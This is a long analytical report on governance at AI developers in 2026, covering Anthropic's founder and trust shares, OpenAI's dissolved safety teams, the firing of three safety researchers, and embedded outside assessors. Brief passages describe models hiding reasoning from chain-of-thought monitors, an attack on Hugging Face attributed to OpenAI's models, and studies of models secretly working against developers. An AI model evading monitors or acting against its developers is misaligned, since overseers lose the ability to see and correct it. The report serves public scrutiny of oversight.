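Anthropic's seven founders direct a single Class F share, which belongs to a company named Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes, including in elections of the directors whom the trust does not choose, and issuing more shares cannot dilute it. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, and a majority usually decides, though some decisions need more. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally split the same way as those of the public's Class A shares.

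The founders own about 10 per cent of Anthropic in roughly equal parts, so four of them, with less than 6 per cent between them, could direct more than half of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that founders could keep their say even after giving away 98 per cent of their shares. But Dario Amodei cannot use the Class F share without support from other founders, so it gives him less personal power than such a share gives a chief executive who holds it alone.

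The founders' control has no fixed end date. A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares, or being removed for cause, according to The Straits Times. Once fewer than three eligible founders have remained for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The trust then keeps its rights, and public shareholders elect the other directors. The board will also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so an outside investor could not replace all the shareholders' directors in one election.

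The founders' share was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of Anthropic's seven drafts, found no such share in the first. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking existing shareholders to approve it. Whether founders gain such control before or after listing matters in law. The founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, are being sued in Delaware because they tried to strengthen their control seven years after listing. Anthropic disclosed the founders' share, Class F, on the cover of its prospectus, where anyone who bought shares in November could read about it.

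Investors can also exert pressure without votes. Amazon and Google hold a class of Anthropic shares that normally carries no votes, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it could probably manage without Google's money for a while. But its commitments to buy computing power are several times larger than its cash, and they would be harder to meet if a safety decision cut its sales.

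### Who can end the trust

Anthropic's lawyers gave its shareholders a way to bypass the trustees from the start. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. Fried calls this a kill switch and thinks it makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who fear removal will not push too far. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the same provision as a reason for doubt, because outsiders could not see how large the majority had to be. The charter in force in October 2026 did not contain the provision, so loops concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at the time.

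The listing appears to have changed who can overrule the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees can do so by acting together. Employees would vote through a special Class E share, whose votes depend almost entirely on how many of their ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. The Class E votes end when the founders' Class F share does. Outside investors cannot outvote the founders in any vote where Class F counts for 50.1 per cent.

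A provision that once protected shareholders from the trustees therefore now seems to protect insiders instead. If the trustees tried to remove the founders and the staff sided with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman, the staff might not have to threaten to resign, because they could win by voting. The trust would be weakest in the kind of dispute that defeated OpenAI's board, and much stronger if the staff and the founders disagreed. If the Class T share disappeared, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose, but no independent body would choose most of the directors.

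| Device | Who could defeat it | How | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's right to replace directors | The Foundation's directors | Never using it | More directors who sit only on the Foundation |
| Terms agreed with the attorneys general | OpenAI's leaders, with the officials' consent | Renegotiation before a listing | Officials who publish what they are asked to change |
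| Public benefit duty | The directors who owe it | A careful record of having considered the public | Shareholders willing to sue |
| Anthropic's Class T share | Founders and employees together | Overruling the trust, or withholding consent to the seventh director | Staff who disagree with the founders |
| Anthropic's Class F share | The founders | Failing to agree, or leaving | Founders who stay and keep enough shares |

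### Whether legal control needs the staff's consent

Some people conclude from OpenAI's experience that none of these devices can work against a determined workforce. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI developer cannot carry out its directors' decisions without its skilled staff.
2. The law cannot make those people work for it.
3. Enough of them have somewhere else to go, and will go if their colleagues do.
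4. The people with legal control would rather give up a decision than lose the staff.

It follows that legal control lasts only while the staff accept how its holders use it.

The second premise is the safest. Courts do not order employees to stay in a job, and California, where both companies have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people joining a competitor.

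A veto needs less cooperation from staff than control over what a company does next, such as building a model. If OpenAI's safety committee refuses to release a model, the staff comply by doing nothing. They might resign and try to build something similar elsewhere, but that would take time, and the original model would stay at OpenAI. The committee still depends on somebody telling it truthfully what the model can do.

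Whether the third premise holds depends on the circumstances. Microsoft could offer jobs to all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees in 2023. Anthropic had about 5,300 in September 2026, and few companies could credibly offer jobs to all of them within a weekend. But shares tie employees to a company less when they can be sold on the stock market than when the company is private. Giving reasons publicly also matters, because employees who have read the evidence against a chief executive are less likely to threaten to leave together.

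The fourth premise concerns the people in control more than the law. Directors with a capable successor ready lose less when staff leave, so they can hold out for longer. An outside enforcer, such as an attorney general, doesn't run the company and need not fear losing its researchers. Directors bound by an agreement with that official can also truthfully tell staff that they have no power to concede.

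OpenAI's change of plan in May 2025 is the best evidence for this reply. The board, the chief executive and the largest potential investors all favoured ending nonprofit control, but it survived because officials outside the company could enforce the law. However, those officials did not face an employee revolt comparable to the one in 2023, and they still settled for a compromise. A governor's allies, pension funds that own the shares and thousands of angry employees might together persuade an attorney general to give way.

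The argument therefore holds only for decisions that need the staff's active work, when the people making them have nobody to replace the staff and no one outside the organisation to enforce the decision. OpenAI's directors were in that position in 2023.

### Guardians who backfire and founders who stay

Fried raises a different objection in "AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk" (2026), written with Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate in law. They think people appointed to guard a company's mission can cause the outcome those guardians most want to prevent. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever overrode them the following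 year by giving the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later separated from its entire ice-cream business.

Fried sees the same result in the failed dismissal of Altman, which he thinks harmed safety at OpenAI. He and Reiter also note that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati gave the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI a body of this kind. But by their count, only three companies have had guardians who could overrule investors, and Anthropic's have not yet faced an open conflict. Some of the safety researchers who left OpenAI might have gone even if the board had never acted. The cases show that guardians can lose badly when they use their full power, but provide little evidence about smaller decisions that guardians influence without open conflict.

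Charters, trusts and special shares that protect a mission from investors can also protect the people in charge from everyone else. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its structure could make it harder to remove directors or complete an unwanted merger, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The company also told buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes, in a passage Lichtenberg quotes.

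In "The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock" (2017), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue against letting founders keep control indefinitely through special shares. A founder may be the best person to lead a company when it lists and a poor choice twenty years later, and a founder who has sold most of his shares loses little from his mistakes. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. The pledge gives them less reason to put profit ahead of safety, but by Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning it also leaves them with less to lose if they manage the company badly.

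Investors have often done well under founders with extra votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, for American technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Three years is too short to show what happens when founders stay for twenty, and better companies may find it easier to sell shares with few votes. Anthropic says its founders need the votes so that the company can be careful with dangerous technology, and share prices don't measure whether a company has done that.

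## Safety teams as reformers and as targets of reorganisation

Charters and special shares determine who may stop a dangerous release, but someone first has to recognise the danger. At an AI developer, this is mainly the safety team's job. The team asks other departments to run more tests, add safeguards or launch later, and it gets its staff, budget and computing power from executives who also want the launch to succeed.

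Computing power is often the hardest resource for a safety team to get. Testers have to run a new model many times to find out whether it can break into a computer network, using chips that could be serving customers or training the next model. A product team can justify its request for those chips by the revenue it expects, while a safety team can usually offer only a better idea of what might go wrong. If the safety team's tests find nothing, the chips will look wasted.

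Few safety teams can stop a release by themselves. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed test results and made a recommendation, but the chief executive or someone he had chosen decided. The OpenAI Foundation's part-time safety committee can also halt a release.

### What ethics staff told interviewers

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd had studied people in a similar position at older technology companies. They interviewed Silicon Valley "ethics owners", whose job was to handle the ethics of their employers' products. "Owning Ethics" (2019) described three beliefs that shaped the job. Engineers trusted clever colleagues to make good choices without outside rules, expected every problem to have a technical fix, and assumed that a company could be only as ethical as its market allowed. An ethics owner who wanted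 something done had to fit it to those beliefs, perhaps by turning a moral objection into a checklist.

For "Where Responsible AI Meets Reality" (2021), Bogdana Rakova and three colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations on four continents. The practitioners said that responsible AI work tended to begin after bad press or other outside pressure, and that it relied on individuals who took the initiative. Their employers seldom had good ways to measure or reward it.

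Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and two colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. In "Walking the Walk of AI Ethics" (2023) they reported the gap between policy and practice that Meyer and Rowan had called decoupling, and attributed it to three things. Companies organised work around product launches, so an ethical objection looked like a delay. Companies also rewarded staff for improving metrics, and ethical harm is hard to measure. Finally, they reorganised so often that ethics staff kept losing the contacts who told them what product teams were building. People who objected anyway took a personal risk, especially those from marginalised backgrounds.

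Reorganisation can weaken a safety team even when nobody intends harm. A safety researcher may have spent a year learning which engineer will admit that a test was rushed. If both move to new teams, the safety team loses that knowledge, even if the company employs as many safety researchers as before.

Ordinary engineers may not be much better placed than safety teams to resolve ethical concerns. For "It's about Power" (2023), David Widder and three colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21. They found that even fairly powerful software engineers often could not resolve their concerns.

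All these studies relied on interviews with people who were willing to talk, few of whom worked on catastrophic risks. Recent evidence from the leading AI developers comes largely from leaks, lawsuits and letters by former staff. It is more detailed than the interviews, but also more one-sided.

### Computing power for the Superalignment team

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. The company promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

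Fortune later reported that the team never got that share, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of computing power would soon have fallen, because the promise covered 20 per cent of what the company had in mid-2023. If the total had then grown fivefold, the team's share would have been 4 per cent.

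That summer a group of senators sent OpenAI a letter asking whether it still planned to honour the commitment (*Letter to OpenAI*, 2024, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office). Sam Altman soon wrote that 20 per cent of computing resources would go to safety across the whole company. This promise is much easier to keep on paper than the original, although it sounds the same. The head of a team with its own allocation will notice a shortfall and complain, but no one person is responsible for a company-wide total. The total can also include work that a product needs anyway, such as filters that stop a chatbot from giving dangerous answers.

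The shortfall may not have been deliberate, since chips were scarce and OpenAI's products needed many of them. But OpenAI made the promise more than seven months after it launched ChatGPT, when it already knew how popular the product was.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in October 2023, tested whether models could cause catastrophes and designed safeguards against them. It had at least three heads in under three years. OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry as head in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had left the team by spring 2025, when a spokesperson said several teams now shared the work. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

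In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

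The two accounts differ less than they seem to. As Constantin points out, nobody disputes that senior staff inside existing teams now handle the separate risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job in the change, and Scandinaro stayed to work on AI systems that improve themselves. The accounts differ on whether people in different teams who report to the same executive still form one team.

| OpenAI team | Its job | What happened to it |
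|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI more capable than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, when both leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | Judging whether the company and the world were ready for very capable AI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left |
| Mission Alignment | Keeping the company's work tied to its stated mission | OpenAI dissolved it in early 2026 |
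| Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic risks | Disputed: OpenAI divided the work by subject in July 2026 but says the team remains |

The four changes may have had different reasons, even though together they look like a policy. Two of the teams ended when their leaders left, and a company might reasonably decide not to replace a leader whose team was built around that person's ideas. The change to Preparedness is harder to explain this way, because its head stayed. The company said it made that change to streamline before selling shares to the public.

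OpenAI's safety leadership changed at about the same time. Johannes Heidecke, the previous safety leader, left that summer, as did the ethics chief, Chloé Bakalar, and the chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Several commercial executives left too, and one source told Axios that the departures were an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). Replacing the safety leader and dividing the risk team within weeks of each other would still have disrupted the work, even if each change was sensible.

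### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had spent the summer pressing for changes.

Korbak and Balesni worked on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. Reviewers can read these notes for signs that the model is planning something it should not. The method fails if a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. By August, Balesni and others had drafted a proposal that AI companies agree not to build such designs. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

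Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit investigating the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The safety staff therefore disagreed among themselves as well as with the product teams.

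Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe enough to use. She had signed a letter in which staff at several companies called for slower AI development.

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a secret technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's security staff, looking for the source of the story, called in Korbak, Wang and Balesni, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had exchanged disappearing messages on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

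The reasons that OpenAI gave them, by their own account, do not match well with what it said afterwards.

| | Reason given, by the employee's account | Employee's reply | What OpenAI said later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had dealt with an outside party through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out the rules | It did not link the dismissals to contact with METR |
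| Balesni | He had used disappearing messages | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets first | Signal was not an approved app, but its use was not the only reason |
| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she reported opening one sensitive message by mistake | It had no problem with the access itself |

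OpenAI said in a public statement on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, 2026). It said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

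Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the day before. They denied leaking the Astra story and said it had damaged their own efforts to get rival companies to agree on limits. They addressed the letter to the Foundation's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise of access for outside assessors, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups.

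OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says they mishandled, and they say it never gave them a written explanation. Both sides could be partly right about the rules, because a policy on which messaging apps staff may use can be clear while the policy on what to tell an outside investigator is still changing.

OpenAI had a strong interest in keeping its model designs secret, because they would be very valuable to competitors. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic also told its employees not to share model designs, although it offered METR broader access. Disappearing messages made the case hard to resolve, because OpenAI could not check what the researchers had sent, and they could not prove that they had sent nothing secret. Korbak said that using disappearing messages is a basic security precaution in Silicon Valley.

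Retaliation is also possible, since all three had been asking for things that some of their superiors resisted. Balesni himself wondered whether tired and suspicious people had simply run the investigation badly, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The best available test may be how OpenAI treated the other employees its security team questioned. The company's explanation would look weak if some of them had also used Signal for work, had not campaigned for anything and kept their jobs, but much stronger if it dismissed people for the same conduct whatever their views.

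OpenAI had already dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak in 2024. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Safety researchers have more reason than most employees to talk to outsiders, because many of the people who can check their work are at nonprofits and universities. A strict rule on outside contact will therefore catch them more often than other employees, even if nobody designed it to.

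Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. His account is secondhand and may overstate the fear, because frightened employees are more likely than others to contact someone who has just lost his job. But in Kuran's model of hidden opinions, the belief that speaking has become riskier is enough to keep people silent, and employees who aren't told why a colleague was dismissed have to guess the reason.

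Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal, and requested answers by 13 November (Constantin, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, 2026). California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging among other things that its culture put growth and speed before safety. An OpenAI spokesman said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major developer had found (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). If the case goes ahead, it may produce internal documents, as Elon Musk's suit did about the events of 2023.

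### Outside assessors

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to give outsiders less access. On 12 September Altman had turned the researchers' campaign into a reform by promising independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.

OpenAI went ahead on 16 November, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo will have six people there for four months and plans to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

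The terms are narrower than Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can interview and may withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but many safety researchers also told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the programme falls far short of the promise.

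Apollo did win some protection. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes terms that say OpenAI may ask for confidential details to be removed from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it does not meet Altman's commitment.

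These terms make the assessors more useful than the critics in Selznick's account of co-optation, who are given a seat but no power. But Apollo still depends on employees being willing to talk, and Wang worries that they will be too afraid to tell assessors what is happening. Outsiders also need time. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's team had six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement it considered worse than human researchers'.

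### Safety as everyone's job at xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023, saying it would be a safer alternative to OpenAI. According to Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, half of its founders had left by February 2026, including Jimmy Ba, who had led its research and safety work. Norman Mu left in the same period. He had run the safety team that produced xAI's first risk management plan and its first model cards, which describe what a model can do and how its developer tested it.

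Musk said that reorganising xAI to improve speed had required parting with some people. But *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* quotes a former employee who called safety "a dead org at xAI", and the company's new structure reportedly showed no safety function. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* cites a former employee who said Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. These sources are few and anonymous, but some of the results were public. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had generated sexualised images of children.

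According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Musk replied that safety is everyone's job at xAI, and that safety teams are powerless and exist to reassure outsiders. He said that Tesla and SpaceX, his car and rocket companies, have no safety team either.

This criticism is partly fair, since the ethics staff whom Ali and her colleagues interviewed would have recognised the powerless department he described. But a leader who finds a safety team powerless could also give it power. The comparison with cars and rockets is weaker still, because outsiders check those products. Tesla's cars have to meet federal safety standards, and SpaceX needs a government licence to launch, so if engineers at either company neglect safety, somebody outside it may find out before the public does. No comparable regulator examined xAI's Grok before each release.

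A lawsuit filed in June 2026 complicates the view that Musk dismantled safety work. Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, says the company dismissed him for raising safety concerns. By his account, Musk told xAI to test its models properly and Ba ignored the instruction. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that Ba dismissed Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. According to Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns*, the complaint says that Ba would rather release an unsafe model than a poor one, and that Musk had to intervene.

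If Kim is right, xAI's chief executive wanted more testing and a senior subordinate quietly resisted and blocked it. That would also show why making safety "everyone's job" is a weak arrangement, since the same man was responsible for both research and safety, and no peer had a reason to object. Kim's allegations are one side of a dispute, and xAI did not immediately comment. They can also be consistent with what the other former employees said, because Musk may have wanted the company to obey the law and Grok to refuse fewer requests.

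Musk seems to accept that developers need an outside check. In July 2026 he proposed that rival companies review one another's most advanced models before release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*).

### Integrated and separate safety teams

Executives who dissolve a safety team and spread its members among other groups usually say they are integrating safety into the work, and sometimes they are. A tester who sits with the engineers sees a design early, when it is easier to change, while a separate team may receive a nearly finished model that it can only approve or delay. But the tester who sits with the engineers may also report to a manager who needs the launch, and work with colleagues who will lose their bonuses if she objects.

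A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what is at stake. For a test to change a release, a tester has to notice the danger, report it to somebody who can act, and persuade that person to act:

chance that a danger changes a release = chance of noticing × chance of reporting × chance of action

| Arrangement | Noticing | Reporting | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers inside the product team, under its manager | 80% | 50% | 60% | 24% |
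| Separate team | 50% | 90% | 50% | 22.5% |
| Testers inside the product team, with pay and promotion decided elsewhere | 80% | 80% | 60% | 38.4% |

The first two arrangements do about equally well on these numbers, and slightly different guesses would reverse their order. The third does better because it keeps the testers close to the work without making them depend on the people they assess. NASA's version of independent technical authority has a similar aim: its engineers work on a project but are funded from a separate budget. In practice the three chances also affect one another, because testers who see that nobody acts on their reports will eventually stop writing them.

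Outsiders cannot measure these chances, but they can ask how a reorganised company actually makes decisions.

| Question | Answer that suggests integration | Answer that suggests a lost independent view | What is known about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a release? | Safety staff, or someone who must answer them in writing | Only executives who want the launch | The 2025 rules left the decision to the chief executive; the Foundation's committee can halt a release |
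| To whom do the testers report? | Someone outside the product's management | The product's manager | The leads for three kinds of risk report to the head of safety |
| Does anyone see all the risks together? | A person or group with the time and staff to compare them | Each specialist sees one field | The head of safety should, but no single team does |
| Who controls their computing power? | The safety staff, through a fixed allocation | Managers of competing projects | Altman promised 20 per cent for safety across the company |
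| What have their findings changed? | Particular releases, with dates and reasons | Nothing anyone can name | The committee's chair testified that it twice asked for delays |

On this evidence, OpenAI's 2026 change looks like a partial loss of independence. The specialists kept a reporting line that ends with a safety executive, which former staff say xAI no longer had. But one executive now has to make the comparisons a whole team used to make. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that if that executive is overloaded, real authority will pass to the specialists.

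Comparing the risks matters because some dangers become clear only when different specialists' findings are considered together. Suppose the cybersecurity lead finds that a model can break into poorly protected networks, but judges this acceptable because customers will supervise it. The lead for self-improvement finds that the model can run long research projects alone, but judges this acceptable because it will work on a closed network. Each finding casts doubt on the condition the other specialist relied on. A team that read both reports would probably notice the problem, but a head of safety who saw only two short summaries might not.

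The dismissals may have harmed independent judgement more than the new reporting lines did, if staff concluded that speaking to assessors is risky. OpenAI could reduce that fear without giving up its secrets by publishing the rules for outside contact and letting someone outside management review any dismissal of safety staff. It could also let the Foundation's committee meet the three specialists without the executives who decide their pay. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models by late October, so someone there was able to stop the work. An account of who first asked for the pause, and how long it took to get an answer, would show the safety staff's influence better than an organisation chart.

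## Researchers with scarce skills as a faction

Safety teams depend on executives for staff and computing power, but executives depend on a small number of researchers who know how to make AI models more capable. Some of these researchers also worry about safety. In 2026 they pressed their employers over political donations, regulation, military work and the release of new models. The companies often moved toward what the researchers wanted, though they were also under other pressures to do so.

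### Why a few people can constrain executives

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) attributes the researchers' influence mainly to their scarcity. AI companies need highly specialised scientists to keep improving their models, and the best are in very short supply. When companies competed for them in 2025, pay packages for the most sought-after reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

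Scarce skills help researchers meet both parts of the exit-threat test, because rival employers make their threat to leave credible and the lack of replacements makes their departure damaging to the employer. High pay has a mixed effect. Researchers who would lose shares they have not yet earned have a reason to stay, but Curi reports that top researchers often have favourable vesting schedules, the timetables on which shares become theirs to keep. Researchers who are already rich can also afford to resign without another job, which in Granovetter's terms means they have a low threshold for joining a protest.

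Researchers also have an audience, because their employers let them post fairly freely on the social network X. A resignation can therefore become national news just as a company is trying to win over investors and regulators. Public posts also let researchers at different companies find out that they agree.

Many of the companies began as idealistic research laboratories that valued openness, and their scientists still share professional norms with those at other companies. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to retain the best people. If that is right, an executive who neglects safety may lose researchers even if nobody organises a protest. But the same norms can also work against safety measures such as access controls, and many researchers mainly want to build the best model, so they act as a faction only on some questions.

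### The dispute over Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million in 2025, in what he called a personal capacity. OpenAI employees criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

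In May 2026 employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that one of them described the meeting as tense. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a post on the subject for staff on 1 June. The published version stated that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. Ten days later Brockman, the company's president, told staff in a Slack message that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to give more.

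Leading the Future had expected another $25 million from the couple in 2026. Brockman never announced that the money would not come, and the New York Times first reported it on 30 September.

His message is the best evidence that staff pressure mattered, since he mentioned the effect on his colleagues alongside the decision. Lovely, drawing on internal Slack messages, presents the decision as one that employees forced. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it has an interest in showing that such pressure works.

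The timing suggests that Brockman may have had doubts earlier. Stan reports that Leading the Future told the New York Times in February to expect the second gift in the first quarter, so the money was already late when employees confronted Lehane in May, though some staff may have complained before then. In an interview that May, Brockman said he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. Most likely, he was already hesitating and his colleagues' anger settled the matter. The concession was also unusually easy because it saved him $25 million and did not require OpenAI to change anything.

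The gift was Brockman's own money, so the case shows researchers influencing an executive more than blocking a reform. They also did not stop the super PAC. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) found it spending millions on at least 48 congressional races in October. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders had given it $50 million, twice the Brockmans' contribution. Some of OpenAI's staff promised the Guardrails Alliance a total of over $200,000 in July, according to Stan, but that is less than 1 per cent of what the Brockmans had already given the other side. Brockman kept his standing, and by August he was becoming more involved at every level of the company, according to Axios.

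The researchers also had trouble judging what they had won. Some welcomed the June post, and one of them, Shantanu Jain, said they could now show it to congressional staff. But Transformer pointed out that the post did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future. On 3 May the head of a group affiliated with Leading the Future had described OpenAI as one of his four funders. Leading the Future denied that OpenAI had ever given it or its affiliates money. Whoever is right, employees who press executives into making a public statement still depend on those executives for the facts in it.

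OpenAI's change of position on regulation may matter more than the donation. The company had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability. Employees expressed disappointment, and within weeks OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger Illinois bill, SB 315. It later backed a California bill on independent auditing at the last minute. Employees told Curi that they had helped bring about this shift. A company spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that policy ultimately followed from what OpenAI was seeing in its own technology. Other sources said executives had come to think some regulation was inevitable and wanted to shape it, in which case they gave up little by agreeing with their staff.

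### A petition that executives signed

In July 2026 employees of several AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,171 signatures by the end of July and more than 1,300 by September.

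The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Staff and executives jointly asked a government to solve a problem that they said no company could solve alone, because each was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. They made no demands of any employer and did not threaten to leave.

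The executives' names made it safer for junior employees to sign, but they also make the total harder to interpret, because signing alongside the chief executive doesn't show a willingness to defy him. The total is also small compared with the companies' combined workforce. Even if all 1,171 signatories had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up less than a quarter of its roughly 5,300 employees. By comparison, at least nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the 2023 letter supporting Sam Altman.

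John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a better reason to value the petition, which is that it helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". As in Kuran's model, a public list of signatories makes hidden worries easier to admit. An executive who has signed will also find it harder to treat an employee as disloyal for voicing the same worry later.

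### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 to protest against irresponsible AI development. He had spent three years helping to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry altogether, writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

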